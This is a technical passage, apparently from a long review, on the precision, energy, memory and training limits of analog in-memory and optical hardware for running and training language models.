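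Heat causes similar problems for optical weights. The resonance of a silicon microring typically moves by about 0.075 nanometres per degree, and a moderately selective ring responds to a band of wavelengths around 0.15 nanometres wide. Warming such a ring by one degree can halve the light it takes from the waveguide. For a weight near the middle of its range, keeping the error below one part in 256 requires holding the temperature steady to about a hundredth of a degree. Controllers can track each ring and adjust its heater, but this takes circuitry and power. Interferometers are less selective, but heat still changes the phase of the light in their arms.

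### The photon budget

Even a perfect optical machine has shot noise, because light arrives as photons and a detector never counts exactly the same number twice. If it expects $N$ photons, the count typically varies by $\sqrt{N}$, so the signal-to-noise ratio is

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{N}{\sqrt{N}} = \sqrt{N}$$

For 256 levels to be distinguishable, the variation at full brightness should be no more than one level. That requires $\sqrt{N} = 256$, or 65,536 photons. A photon at the telecommunications wavelength of 1,550 nanometres carries $1.28 \times 10^{-19}$ joules, so each output needs about 8.4 femtojoules of light.

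That energy covers the whole sum, however many products the sum contains, because all the beams fall on the same detector. In a sum of 4,096 products, each multiplication needs 16 photons. Anderson and colleagues expect very wide models to work with less than one photon per multiplication.

| Effective bits | Photons per output | Light per output | Per MAC, 128 products | Per MAC, 4,096 products |
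|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 256 | 0.03 fJ | 0.0003 fJ | 0.000008 fJ |
| 8 | 65,536 | 8.4 fJ | 0.07 fJ | 0.002 fJ |
| 10 | 1 million | 134 fJ | 1.0 fJ | 0.03 fJ |
| 12 | 17 million | 2,150 fJ | 17 fJ | 0.5 fJ |
| 16 | 4.3 billion | 550,000 fJ | 4,300 fJ | 134 fJ |

The table counts only light that reaches the detector. If 1.4% gets through, as in the 16-by-16 mesh discussed in the previous section, the laser has to emit about 70 times as much. At 8 bits and 128 products, this comes to 4.7 femtojoules per MAC, about one hundredth of what a B200 uses. The laser also wastes some of its electrical power, and designs that represent values only by brightness may need up to four separate sums to handle signed inputs and weights. Even with these additions, overcoming shot noise at 8 bits takes relatively little energy.

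Thermal noise in the receiver can exceed shot noise if the detector and its wiring have a high capacitance. At 10 femtofarads, thermal noise is equivalent to about 40 electrons, well below the 256 from shot noise in the 8-bit case. At 1 picofarad, which is plausible if the detector and amplifier are on separate chips, thermal noise rises to about 400 electrons.

### Why ten bits is a practical ceiling

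McMahon gives a limit of about 10 effective bits for analog computers. No law of physics sets this limit, but reaching 10 bits requires keeping the total error to about a thousandth of the full range. Four independent errors of 0.1% each combine to 0.2%, which is enough to lose one bit of precision.

Reducing random noise with larger capacitors, extra photons or repeated readings takes four times the energy for each extra bit of precision, so going from 10 to 16 bits multiplies the energy by 4,096. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that stay the same from one reading to the next, such as those from a wrongly programmed weight or a misaligned lens. Keeping the hardware stable is just as demanding. Even Syed and colleagues' cell, with its reduced sensitivity to heat, changes by 0.1% if the temperature moves by 0.08 degrees.

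Digital circuits keep noise from accumulating by restoring each signal to a clean 0 or 1 at every step, and they gain precision by adding bits. Analog machines can also gain precision by splitting numbers into pieces, but they then lose some of their simplicity.

Ten bits is generally enough for running a neural network, though training needs more precise gradients. Errors could still build up over many layers. McMahon cites a simulation in which a network with 60 optical layers was as accurate as its 8-bit digital version, but adds that optical experiments need to confirm such predictions.

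### Training networks to tolerate errors

Hardware-aware training adds simulated hardware errors to a network's weights during training. Each training step computes the network's output with the disturbed weights, then updates the original weights. Over many steps with different errors, training finds weights that can change slightly with little effect on the output.

Le Gallo and colleagues trained an image classifier normally for 300 passes through the data, then for another 200 with twice the expected programming noise and with noise on the outputs. On the real chip, its accuracy was within 1 percentage point of the software version's when each weight used two devices, and within 1.5 points when each used one. A network with 4.1 million weights that writes image captions did essentially as well on the chip as in software. Both networks are tiny compared with language models.

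Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025), in *Analog Foundation Models*, applied the method to two language models, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion weights) and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. They didn't have the original training data, so each model generated 20 billion tokens of text. A copy of each model then learned to reproduce the original's predictions on this text. The training added random errors of about 2–3% of each channel's largest weight to the copy's weights, limited inputs and outputs to 8 bits, and clipped large weights. Clipping helped more than adding noise did, because it lets the other weights use more of the conductance range and so stand out better from the noise.

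The table shows average scores on nine tests, in percent. The columns with noise show scores with simulated programming errors, which are based on measurements of IBM's 64-core chip.

| Version | Phi-3-mini, no noise | Phi-3-mini, with noise | Llama-3.2-1B, no noise | Llama-3.2-1B, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit weights | 70.0 | 62.0 | 45.5 | 35.7 |
| Analog foundation model | 68.4 | 66.2 | 43.2 | 40.9 |
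| 4-bit weights, fixed input range (LLM-QAT) | 65.7 | 60.6 | 40.2 | 37.9 |
| 4-bit weights, input range set per token (SpinQuant) | 67.6 | 43.7 | 42.4 | 33.0 |

With noise, the analog models score slightly higher than the 4-bit digital models that use a fixed input range, but about 1.5 points lower than those that adjust the range for each token. Büchel and colleagues think this adjustment adds too much overhead for an analog chip, but a GPU can do it. "Comparable to 4-bit digital" is a fair summary, though it omits the better digital method's small lead. The analog models also run on digital hardware. Rounded to 4 bits, the Phi-3-mini version scores 66.6%, slightly better than with analog noise.

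Losses on difficult tasks were larger than the averages. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Phi-3-mini fell from 79.9% to 58.5% with noise, and hardware-aware training brought it back only to 71.4%. Without that training, the score also varied widely between simulated sets of errors, with a standard deviation of 8.1 points, so two chips holding the same model could differ noticeably in ability. Training reduced the standard deviation to about one point. Noise also affected safety. The original Phi-3-mini refused 82% of harmful prompts without noise and 73% with it, while the analog version refused 81% with noise.

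Training the Phi-3-mini version took 96 older GPUs about 230 hours. It used under 1% of the tokens used to train the original model, but every new model would need the same additional training. The test also doesn't fully represent a working chip, because attention and the key-value cache stayed in 16-bit digital form, and the main results included programming errors but not drift or read noise. In a smaller test on two benchmarks, the analog model tolerated drift and read noise better than the others.

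Moving attention into analog arrays would add errors. In simulations of small optical models, Anderson and colleagues found attention more tolerant of noise than the other layers. However, *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference on Analog Compute-In-Memory Systems* (2026) found that noise in the cache does disproportionate harm when it affects the first or most recent tokens, and proposed protecting those tokens.

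Errors can also build up from token to token, because a model that writes a wrong word must use it as context for everything that follows. Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Autoregression*, suggest using diffusion language models, which fill in a masked text and revise it over several steps. In their simulations, more steps reduced the harm from noise but slowed the output. This approach requires a different kind of model from the ones most companies now run.

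### Adapters and correction without retraining

Low-rank adapters avoid retraining the whole model. The main weight matrix $W$ stays in the analog array, and training changes only two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, so the layer computes

$$y = Wx + BAx$$

For a 4,096-by-4,096 layer and a rank of 8, the adapter has 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many as the layer itself. In *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters*, Li, Ferro and colleagues (2026) put the adapters in digital circuits, where they can correct for hardware errors and adapt the model to a new task. They estimate an overhead of only 4% per layer when the analog and digital work overlap.

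Li, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, also account for errors in writing the adapters to analog devices. Their method accumulates small updates until they are large enough to program. It improved the performance of Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights under simulated noise.

Karfakis and Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, need no training at all. They rewrite each layer so that it performs the same calculation with numbers that suit the hardware better:

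1. Digital circuits subtract the average value of each input before it enters the array. They add back that average's contribution to the output afterwards, so the array doesn't have to compute it.
2. A rotation mixes the layer's outputs so that no single output is much larger than the rest. For example, outputs of 8, 0, 0 and 0 become 4, 4, 4 and −4. The ADC then needs only half the range, so its steps can be half as large. Digital adders undo the rotation after conversion.
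3. Another rotation mixes the inputs within each array. Together the rotations also spread out unusually large weights, which lets typical weights use more of the conductance range.

In simulations of phase-change and resistive arrays one day after programming, image classifiers came within 4.2 percentage points of floating-point accuracy with 6- and 8-bit ADCs. Among language models, Qwen3-8B and the 14-billion-weight Phi-4 came within 4 points, while smaller models had larger gaps. On resistive memory with 6-bit ADCs, Phi-4 scored 27.0% without the correction and 72.2% with it, compared with 74.4% in floating point. The correction adds less than 1% to the number of operations.

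The method is nearly as accurate as hardware-aware training. On four tests under similar noise, it scored 78.4% with Phi-3-mini, compared with 79.7% for the analog foundation model. With Llama-3.2-1B, it scored 42.8%, compared with 45.5%. Because the method needs no training and seems to improve with model size, it is probably the more practical choice for large models.

In one layer of Qwen3-1.7B, the first token of the prompt produced an input of 17,616, while the other tokens stayed below about 9. Karfakis and Gupta compute the first token digitally in advance, because otherwise the input range would be far too wide for the other tokens.

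All of these language-model results come from simulation, though several use noise measured on real devices. Büchel and colleagues note that tests of error-tolerant training on recent analog chips had covered only networks with fewer than 50 million weights. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) reports that even the earlier simulated studies used language models with 1 to 3 billion weights. The Phi-4 results extend the range to 14 billion, still far below the size of frontier models.

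### Buying precision back

Hardware can also recover precision directly, by using more devices or repeating measurements. Storing each weight in two devices instead of one added less than one bit of precision on IBM's chip and doubled the number of devices in use. Averaging four measurements adds about one bit if the error is random.

Shared exponents, the per-block scale factors that Lightmatter's processor uses, help keep small values from disappearing below the noise, but they don't make the multiplication more accurate. The chip also has to find the largest value in each block and rescale the results before adding them. Giving every column its own range adds even more overhead, because the extra reference circuits can take up as much area as the ADC, according to Karfakis and Gupta.

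Bit-slicing can reach any precision in principle, but the work grows with the square of the number of slices. With 4-bit slices, an 8-bit multiplication takes four partial products and a 16-bit one takes sixteen. The partial products must also be accurate, because in the 8-bit case an error of one unit in the product of the two high slices becomes an error of 256 units in the answer.

In 2025, a Peking University group led by Zhong Sun described a resistive-memory solver in *Nature Electronics* that combines bit-slicing with repeated correction. It solves equations of the form $Ax = b$, where $A$ is a known matrix and $x$ the unknown vector. One analog circuit quickly finds an approximate answer. Another uses bit-slicing to multiply that answer by $A$ with high precision, to find how far the result is from $b$. The first circuit then estimates a correction, and the process repeats.

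Solving $3x = 1$ shows why this works. Suppose the rough solver always multiplies by 0.3 instead of by one third. Its first answer is 0.3, and $3 \times 0.3 = 0.9$, which leaves an error of 0.1. Multiplying that error by 0.3 gives a correction of 0.03, so the next answer is 0.33, and the one after that is 0.333. Each round adds a correct digit, even though the solver still multiplies by 0.3.

With 3-bit devices, the group solved 16-by-16 problems to 24-bit precision. It projects that larger systems than it built would have 1,000 times the throughput and 100 times the energy efficiency of digital processors at the same precision. The approach does little for language models, because their layers compute the product $Wx$ rather than solve an equation. Checking that product accurately takes another high-precision multiplication, which is the work the analog array was meant to avoid.

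### Whether 4-bit models favour analog

Digital models now often use 4-bit weights, which seems to suit analog hardware whose weights are precise to about 4 bits. Where random noise limits precision, going from 8 to 4 bits also cuts the energy analog hardware needs by a factor of 256, while the B200's energy per MAC at peak throughput only halves.

The analog saving is smaller in practice because a 4-bit model still needs accurate sums. A digital chip multiplies 4-bit numbers but adds the products in a much wider format, whereas an analog chip has to read each sum through an ADC. Karfakis and Gupta found that 4-bit ADCs lowered the accuracy of language models by another 3 points on average, so coarse outputs may be acceptable for some uses. Compared with 8-bit weights, 4-bit weights also halve the data a digital chip must fetch, which leaves less data movement for in-memory computing to avoid.

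A model that tolerates rounding does not necessarily tolerate noise. Rounding errors are known in advance, so a quantization method can choose rounded weights whose errors offset one another. Random errors upset that balance. In Büchel and colleagues' tests, adding analog noise cost a 4-bit Phi-3-mini quantized with SpinQuant 24 points, compared with 8 points for the original 16-bit model. A model prepared for 4-bit digital hardware may therefore be a worse starting point for an analog chip than the original.

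Digital hardware currently has the stronger case. Four-bit models make analog computing more feasible, but they also make digital computing cheaper, and a GPU can run the same models without noise or drift. Analog hardware would have a clearer advantage if models tolerated much coarser outputs as well as coarser weights.

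## Running a whole language model

An efficient multiplying array saves energy only if the rest of the machine keeps up with it. The machine needs room for all the weights, attention multiplies numbers that change with every token, and digital circuits have to handle the steps between multiplications. IBM Research's *Tile efficiency is not system efficiency* explains that arrays also need a fast on-chip network to deliver the right activations on time.

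### Fitting the weights on the chip

One of the larger analog chips on sale holds 64 million 4-bit weights. A model with a trillion weights, such as Kimi-K2 (mentioned in Pan, Xia et al., 2025), would need about 15,600 of these chips, or about 238,000 of IBM's 64-core chips, which hold 4.2 million weights each.

The table compares two research chips with a 24-gigabyte stack of HBM3E that stores 4-bit weights and covers roughly 120 square millimetres.

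| Hardware | Weights per square millimetre | Area for a trillion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter photonic core | 47 | 21,000 m² |
| IBM 64-core phase-change chip | 29,000 | 34 m² |
| HBM3E stack | 400 million | 0.0025 m² |

The IBM design would fill about 490 silicon wafers, even if every chip worked. The photonic design would cover three football pitches. The same weights fit in 21 HBM stacks, and three B200 GPUs have 24 stacks between them. Stacking eight memory dies makes HBM eight times denser, but even a single die is about 1,700 times denser than IBM's chip.

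The comparison leaves out the GPU's own silicon, which does the multiplying that HBM can't. But a GPU reuses the same multipliers for every weight, while a weight-stationary chip needs a multiplying cell for each weight and converters for every array.

### Idle arrays and mixture-of-experts models

Most of those cells would be idle most of the time. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, and each layer has about four multiplications by fixed weights that must happen in sequence, so a token passes through about 320 stages. With a single user, only one stage is busy at a time, or 0.3% of the machine.

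Tokens for other users can occupy the remaining stages at the same time. If each stage takes half a microsecond, as on IBM's chip in its accurate mode, a machine with every stage occupied would produce two million tokens per second. An operator with less demand can't buy a smaller machine, because the whole model has to fit, whereas a GPU operator can serve fewer users with a few shared chips.

Phase-change and flash cells hold their weights without power, so leaving them idle wastes chip area more than energy. The converters and digital circuits around them still leak some power, and so do SRAM cells.

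Mixture-of-experts models leave even more of the machine idle. DeepSeek-R1 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, or 5.5%, according to *DeepSeek vs. ChatGPT*. The unused experts take up cheap memory on a GPU, but on a weight-stationary chip they also take up arrays and converters. Tokens can also queue for popular experts while other experts sit idle.

Compressing the model doesn't automatically solve the problem, because the compressed weights can leave most of an array empty. de Lima and colleagues replace large weight matrices with products of matrices that contain mostly zeros. If a layer has blocks of 32 by 32 weights and the arrays are 256 by 256, a simple layout fills only 12.5% of the cells. Their method packs blocks from several matrices into the same array, but the array then has to process them one after another.

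Sharing converters and other supporting circuits suits mixture-of-experts models better. *Area-Efficient In-Memory Computing for Mixture-of-Experts via Multiplexing and Caching* (2026) describes a design in which several experts share these circuits, which makes the expert layers up to 2.2 times more area-efficient.

IBM's proposal goes further by using 3D memory, which stacks many layers of cells above one set of supporting circuits. Each layer, or tier, holds one expert, and only the selected tier works at a time. Idle experts therefore need few more resources than they would in ordinary memory. But two tokens that need different tiers of the same stack must be processed one after the other.

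*Deep Neural Network Inference with Analog In-Memory Computing* (Le Gallo, 2025) summarises IBM's simulations of an abstract 3D system, though nobody has built the hardware. The simulated system had up to 20 times the throughput per unit of area of an A100 and up to 1,000 times the energy efficiency. With hardware-aware training, a mixture-of-experts model stayed within 1% of its software accuracy on a text-prediction test, at noise levels comparable to those of the 64-core chip.

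The 1,000-fold figure probably depends on a comparison with a GPU running far below its peak. An A100 tensor core uses about 0.7 picojoules per operation, or 1.4 TOPS/W. Improving on that by a factor of 1,000 would take 1,400 TOPS/W, over 140 times the best figure for IBM's 64-core chip. But a GPU decoding for one user manages only about 0.01 TOPS/W, so a 1,000-fold improvement on that would take only 10 TOPS/W, which the 64-core chip nearly reaches in its less accurate mode. Converters and local digital circuits use over 75% of that chip's power. Stacking more memory above them saves area, but each conversion still takes the same energy.

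Digital designs can also use 3D memory. Stratum, a system by Pan and colleagues, places digital processors next to stacked DRAM. They report up to 8.29 times the decode throughput of GPUs and 7.66 times the energy efficiency on mixture-of-experts models. These gains are much smaller than IBM's simulated ones, but Stratum needs no analog converters and its arithmetic stays exact.

*ThAME* (Dhingra, Pal and colleagues, 2026) combines DRAM with non-volatile memory made from ferroelectric transistors. The design also addresses the irregular traffic that experts create. Each token goes to a different set of experts, and the next layer can't start until the slowest of them has finished. In simulations, ThAME was up to 15.7 times faster and 9.8 times more energy-efficient than competing designs.

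### Why attention is hard

Attention compares each new token with the stored keys of earlier tokens, then uses the results to combine their stored values. Both steps are multiplications that use the key-value cache, which grows with every token. Ielmini and Pedretti contrast this growing cache with the weights of ordinary layers, which a chip can program once and reuse for the life of the model.

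The number of writes is large. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers with eight key-value heads each, and every head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers. Each token therefore adds

$$80 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 163{,}840$$

numbers to the cache.

A core on IBM's 64-core chip has 32 programming circuits. If all 32 work at once and each cell takes the full 27 microseconds, writing one key takes four rounds, or about 0.1 milliseconds. Even if all eight heads write their keys and values at the same time, writing to 80 layers in sequence takes 8.6 milliseconds, which limits a user to about 116 tokens per second.

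That speed might be acceptable, but the cells would wear out. Suppose an array holds a window of 1,024 tokens and takes in 1,000 tokens per second, most of them from prompts. It would then rewrite each cell about once per second. A resistive cell that survives a million writes would last 12 days. A phase-change cell that survives 100 million would last about three years with one pulse per write, but only about 40 days with 30 pulses.

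Many hybrid designs therefore keep attention digital. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* computes attention and the experts most sensitive to noise digitally, and puts most of the other experts in analog arrays. Digital attention avoids the writing problem, but the chip still has to move the whole cache for every token.

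### Attention in gain cells

Gain cells can be rewritten quickly and barely wear out, which makes them the most promising analog option for the cache. Leroux, Manea and colleagues (2025), in *Analog in-memory computing attention mechanism for fast and energy-efficient large language models*, designed a circuit that uses them for both attention multiplications:

1. Digital-to-analog converters write the new token's key into one array and its value into another.
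2. The token's query enters the key array as pulses of different lengths. Each column's total charge measures how well the query matches one earlier token.
3. A circuit turns each positive charge into another pulse, up to a maximum length. Negative charges produce no pulse.
4. These pulses enter the value array, which produces the weighted sum of the values.
5. A counter measures the length of the final pulses and gives a digital result.

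The signal stays analog between the two multiplications, so the design needs no conventional ADCs. The design also replaces softmax, the usual function for weighting tokens, because softmax divides by a sum over the whole text, which would require connecting all the arrays. Leroux and colleagues cite evidence that a similar substitute works as well as softmax in models with up to 7 billion weights.

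The design uses 4-bit queries, 3-bit keys and values, and 5-bit outputs. Each attention head stores the latest 1,024 tokens in 16 pairs of 64-by-64 arrays and overwrites the oldest token when the arrays are full.

In circuit simulations, attention for one token took 65 nanoseconds and 6.1 nanojoules per head. Digital control and routing used about 4 nanojoules of that, roughly twice as much as the arrays and their pulse circuits together. Leroux and colleagues compared 12 simulated heads with measurements on an H100 GPU and calculated that the analog design would be 100 times faster and use 70,000 times less energy.

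The energy comparison overstates the analog design's advantage. Twelve heads use about 73 nanojoules, so the ratio implies that the H100 used 5.1 millijoules. Reading the same cache from HBM at 16 bits per number should take about 0.3 millijoules, based on the 11.7 picojoules per bit that Vartziotis and colleagues use. Much of the other 4.8 millijoules probably comes from running a tiny job for one user on a large GPU. If only the GPU's memory access is counted, the analog design still has a 4,000-fold advantage for attention alone, or about 1,000-fold if the GPU stores the cache at 4 bits per number.

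Accuracy was also reasonable. After fine-tuning with the hardware's constraints, a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million weights) averaged 41.8% on six language tests. The public GPT-2 averaged 43.0%, and an ordinary model with the same amount of training as the hardware version averaged 41.5%. At 1.5 billion weights, the hardware version averaged 51.7%, the public model 55.1%, and the equally trained ordinary model 50.2%.

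Scaling up the cache would take a lot of silicon. One head occupies 0.5 square millimetres and stores about 131,000 numbers. At that density, the cache of a single Llama 3 70B user with 4,096 tokens would fill 2,560 square millimetres, or about three of the largest chips that factories can print. With 128,000 tokens, it would fill more than a wafer. Leroux and colleagues expect future cells in 12 stacked layers to be far denser. The cells for the 4,096-token cache would then occupy only about 16 square millimetres, not counting the circuits around them.

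Leakage also becomes more serious in a complete system. The simulated silicon cell loses most of its charge in about 5 milliseconds, which is long enough only because the simulation assumes 0.8 microseconds per token. Cells with oxide transistors could hold their charge for several seconds, but filling the 1,024-token window at 100 tokens per second takes ten seconds, so even these cells would probably need refreshing.

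### Where an optical chip gets its weights

Optics has no practical equivalent of DRAM. An optical chip can keep a small matrix in its modulators, but a large model's weights and cache have to stay in electronic memory, and the chip has to fetch them from there, as a GPU does.

*Implementation of transformer-based LLMs with large-scale optoelectronic neurons* (Na, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a design for an optical processor for GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. A grid of 2,048 by 3,072 tiny light emitters sits above a matching grid of detectors. Each row of emitters carries the activations of one token, and the detectors in each column multiply the light by one output's weights. Each detector adds up its products over time, so one analog-to-digital conversion can cover more than 12,000 of them.

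The calculated efficiency is 74 TOPS/W at 8 bits, over 16 times the B200's peak. But this figure excludes the power of the eight HBM3E stacks that supply the weights. The chip reads 5.12 terabytes per second and writes back about a tenth as much. At the paper's 3.4 picojoules per bit, this traffic takes about 153 watts, compared with 172 watts for the optical chip. Including the memory power lowers the efficiency to 39 TOPS/W. At 11.7 picojoules per bit, it would be 18 TOPS/W, four times the B200's peak.

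Even that comparison assumes that all 2,048 rows are busy, as they can be in prefill. In decode, one user's new token fills only one row. The chip still has to go through all the weights, which takes 57 milliseconds, so it produces about 17 tokens per second. By the bandwidth formula, a B200 with 8-bit weights could reach 46.

Batching would fill more rows, but the memory is almost full. The eight stacks hold 192 gigabytes, and the weights take up 175. The remaining 17 gigabytes can hold the caches of only about three users with 2,048 tokens each, even at 8 bits, because GPT-3's cache is unusually large. More HBM would help, but the designers would then face the same memory problem as GPU designers.

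### LightCode's energy saving without a speed gain

A more modest plan is to keep the GPU and give some of its work to an optical unit. *LightCode* (Tomich, Zhong and Englund, 2025) describes a compiler that assigns each operation to one of the two processors. It lists the available versions of every operation and picks the combination that takes the least total energy or time, including the energy or time needed to move data between the processors.

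In simulations of prefill for GPT-2 and Llama-7B, the compiler moved all the multiplications by weights to the optical unit when the goal was to save energy. This cut energy use by up to 50% on the longest texts. When the goal was to save time, the compiler usually left these multiplications on the GPU, and offloading work to the optical unit never made the models faster.

The assumed hardware largely explains the lack of a speed gain. The GPU in the simulation has 144 cores and does about 123 trillion operations per second. The optical unit has one core that computes 20 products at a time at 9.7 gigahertz, or about 194 billion products per second. A larger optical array could compete on speed if memory could supply data fast enough.

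The energy saving also depends on the simulation's assumptions. It assumes that an optical MAC uses 40 femtojoules and a GPU MAC uses 70, whereas the B200 uses 444 at its 8-bit peak. A less efficient GPU would make the optical saving larger, but the simulation leaves out noise, drift and calibration, and it doesn't cover decode. For a 400-token prompt on Llama-7B, the optical unit used 49% of the system's energy, so even if optical arithmetic used no energy, the total would only fall by about half.

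### The gain for the whole system

A simple formula shows how far a better multiplier can reduce a system's energy use. Suppose a share $s$ of the energy becomes $g$ times cheaper and the rest stays the same. If the original system used one unit of energy, the new one uses $(1 - s)$ for the unchanged part and $s/g$ for the improved part. The overall gain is therefore

$$\text{gain} = \frac{1}{(1 - s) + s/g}$$

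The gain is about 17 with $s = 95\%$ and $g = 100$, but only 2.6 with $s = 70\%$ and $g = 8$. It can't exceed $1/(1 - s)$, however large $g$ becomes.

The right value of $s$ depends on what the new hardware replaces. Tomich and colleagues say that large language models spend over 95% of their time and energy on dense multiplications, but this figure includes fetching the weights. An optical chip that still loads its weights from HBM therefore replaces only part of that share.

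| Share of energy | What it covers | Gain if 8 times cheaper | Gain if 100 times cheaper | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Dense multiplications, including data movement | 5.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 86% | Multiplications by fixed weights in the SMART-AIMC model | 4.0 | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| 70% | An illustrative middle case | 2.6 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 62% | Data movement in decode, as cited by de Lima and colleagues | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
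| 35% | HBM on an H200, as a share of its power budget | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The 86% follows from the SMART-AIMC result in which including attention reduced a 7-fold gain to 3.8-fold. The 35% comes from measurements of a GPU reading memory at high speed. That figure may understate the possible saving, because the GPU may have drawn less than its full power budget and because keeping the weights stationary would also avoid moving data inside the processor.

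Batching also changes how much of the memory traffic comes from weights. When Llama 3 70B serves one user with a short text, nearly all the traffic is weights. With 280 users and 4,096 tokens each, weights account for only 28% and the cache for the rest, so keeping the weights in place would reduce memory energy by a factor of 1.4 at most. Attention hardware such as the gain-cell design, which keeps the cache in place, could reduce it by a factor of up to 3.6. A machine that did both could save much more, but it would need enough dense memory to hold the weights and the cache.

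The formula also assumes that the remaining 5% or 30% doesn't grow, but analog systems add work there, including conversions, error correction and adding partial sums from many arrays. Servers also need power for host processors, networking and cooling, and savings inside the accelerator reduce that power only indirectly, if at all.

### Which workloads fit best

Any design that is slow to write is better suited to a model that stays in use for months than to one that changes every few days, because the weights need reprogramming less often. *Analog in-memory computing for large language model inference*, another IBM overview, also treats analog arrays as one part of a mixed system, suited to only some operations.

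Large batches suit optical machines that load their weights from memory. Lumai, a British company that combines optical multiplication with a digital chip, aims at this kind of work. Its chief executive told SemiWiki that the technology is well suited to high-throughput inference limited by computation, which describes prefill better than decode with few users.

Machines that keep all their weights in place are best suited to tight latency limits. If each of Llama 3 70B's 320 stages took half a microsecond on such a machine, the multiplications would take 0.16 milliseconds per token, whereas a B200 needs 17.5 milliseconds just to read the 16-bit weights. Attention, digital processing and communication among thousands of chips would reduce that advantage. Digital chips that keep weights in SRAM, which Patel and Singh also review, compete for the same customers.

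Small models on personal devices avoid many of these problems because they fit on few chips, serve one user and rarely change. Le Gallo describes an IBM design for embedded devices that would take up about 30 square millimetres and use about 1 watt. Its estimated speed approaches that of high-end phone processors, even though it uses a much older manufacturing process. Le Gallo argues that in-memory computing may be the only way to run a large language model on a device the size of a thumb drive, though doing so would depend on much denser 3D memory.

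### The largest models on real hardware

The largest well-documented demonstration on analog electronic arrays is still IBM's speech-transcription network, with 45 million weights. It is not a general language model, and a trillion-weight model is about 22,000 times larger. The larger models that Büchel and colleagues adapted ran only in simulation.

Optical hardware has run much larger models with the help of digital processors. In April 2026, Lumai (2026) launched Iris Nova, which it calls the first optical system to run language models with billions of weights in real time. According to Lumai's *A first for optical compute*, the server runs Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. In earlier laboratory work, ZEN-2 ran a model with about 3 million weights in its main layers.

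A hybrid server can run a 70-billion-weight model without 70 billion optical weights by keeping the model in electronic memory and sending matrices to the optical processor in pieces. Lumai advertises energy savings of up to 90% for the Iris family. By the formula above, a 10-fold saving requires the new hardware to take over work that accounted for at least 90% of the original energy use, even if the new hardware uses no energy at all. If it does that work with a hundredth of the energy, the work must have accounted for about 91%. Such a saving is therefore possible only if the system also avoids most of the energy that conventional servers spend on moving data.

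## Training on analog and optical hardware

The machines described so far run networks with fixed weights, usually found by training on digital computers. Training takes more arithmetic and more precision than inference, and it constantly rewrites the memory cells, the operation that analog hardware performs worst.

### What training adds

Gokmen and Haensch (2019), in *Algorithm for Training Neural Networks on Resistive Device Arrays*, divide the training of a layer into three operations:

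1. The forward pass computes $y = Wx$, as in inference.
2. The backward pass starts from the error in the network's final output and works back through the layers. Each layer multiplies the error signal $\delta$ at its outputs by the transposed weights, $z = W^T\delta$, and passes the result to the layer before it. This method is called backpropagation.
3. The update changes each weight by $\eta\,\delta_i x_j$, where the learning rate $\eta$ is a small number.

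Each of the three operations takes about one multiplication per weight, so training on a token takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as running the model on it. The hardware also has to store each layer's activations until the backward pass reaches that layer.

In principle, a crossbar can do the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight update in place. For the backward pass, errors enter along the columns and currents add up along the rows, which multiplies the errors by the transposed weight matrix without moving any weights. For the update, pulses on the rows and columns change all the cells at once. *Neural Network Training with Asymmetric Crosspoint Elements* (2022) points out that the array can do this without reading any cells, whereas correcting cells individually takes up to $N^2$ operations in an $N$-by-$N$ array.

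Training is difficult because the weight updates are tiny. Suppose an analog cell stores a weight between −1 and 1 in steps of 0.02, and each of 100 training examples requires an increase of 0.001. A digital chip with enough precision adds these up to 0.1. If the analog cell rounds each increase to the nearest step, every increase becomes zero and the weight never changes.

Random pulses solve this problem on average. The chip turns the activation and the error into random pulse trains, and a cell moves by one step only when a row pulse and a column pulse coincide. If the row pulses 25% of the time and the column 20%, they coincide 5% of the time. Over 100 updates the cell takes about five steps, which gives the correct total of 0.1. But the result is noisy, with a standard deviation of about 2.2 steps, or 0.044.

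The pulses also wear out the cells. At the same rate, training on a trillion tokens one at a time would send each cell 50 billion pulses, far more than the writes that resistive or phase-change cells survive (though small pulses probably do less damage than full writes). A GPU, by contrast, adds up the gradients from a large batch of tokens and changes each weight once.

### Tiki-Taka and unequal steps

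Noise averages out to some extent, but a consistent bias does not. In most resistive cells an upward pulse and a downward pulse change the conductance by different amounts. Gokmen and Haensch describe the effect on an update as

$$\Delta w_{actual} = \Delta w - |\Delta w|\,G(w)$$

where $\Delta w$ is the change requested and $G(w)$ measures the asymmetry at the current weight. One of their example devices has $G(w) = 1.66w$. At a weight of 0.3, $G$ is about 0.5, so a requested increase of 0.02 produces only 0.01, while a requested decrease of 0.02 produces 0.03. One of each should cancel out, but together they lower the weight by 0.02. Noisy gradients therefore drag every weight towards its symmetry point, where the two steps are equal, whatever the training data call for.

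Gokmen and Haensch's Tiki-Taka algorithm makes use of this drag. It splits the weights between two arrays, so that

$$W = \gamma A + C$$

Before training, the chip sends alternating up and down pulses until each cell in $A$ settles at its symmetry point. It then copies each cell's conductance to a reference cell, so that the symmetry point counts as zero. During training, $A$ collects the gradients, and the chip regularly reads $A$ and transfers part of its contents to $C$, which holds the long-term weights. Once the gradients average zero, the drag pulls $A$ back to zero and $C$ stops changing.

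In simulations of three types of network, asymmetric devices trained this way were as accurate as ideal devices trained with ordinary gradient descent. *Analog In-memory Training on General Non-ideal Resistive Elements* (2025) shows theoretically that ordinary gradient descent on asymmetric devices converges to a biased solution, while Tiki-Taka can converge exactly if the symmetry point of $A$ is zero. Meeting this condition on a real chip requires finding every cell's symmetry point and keeping it from drifting.

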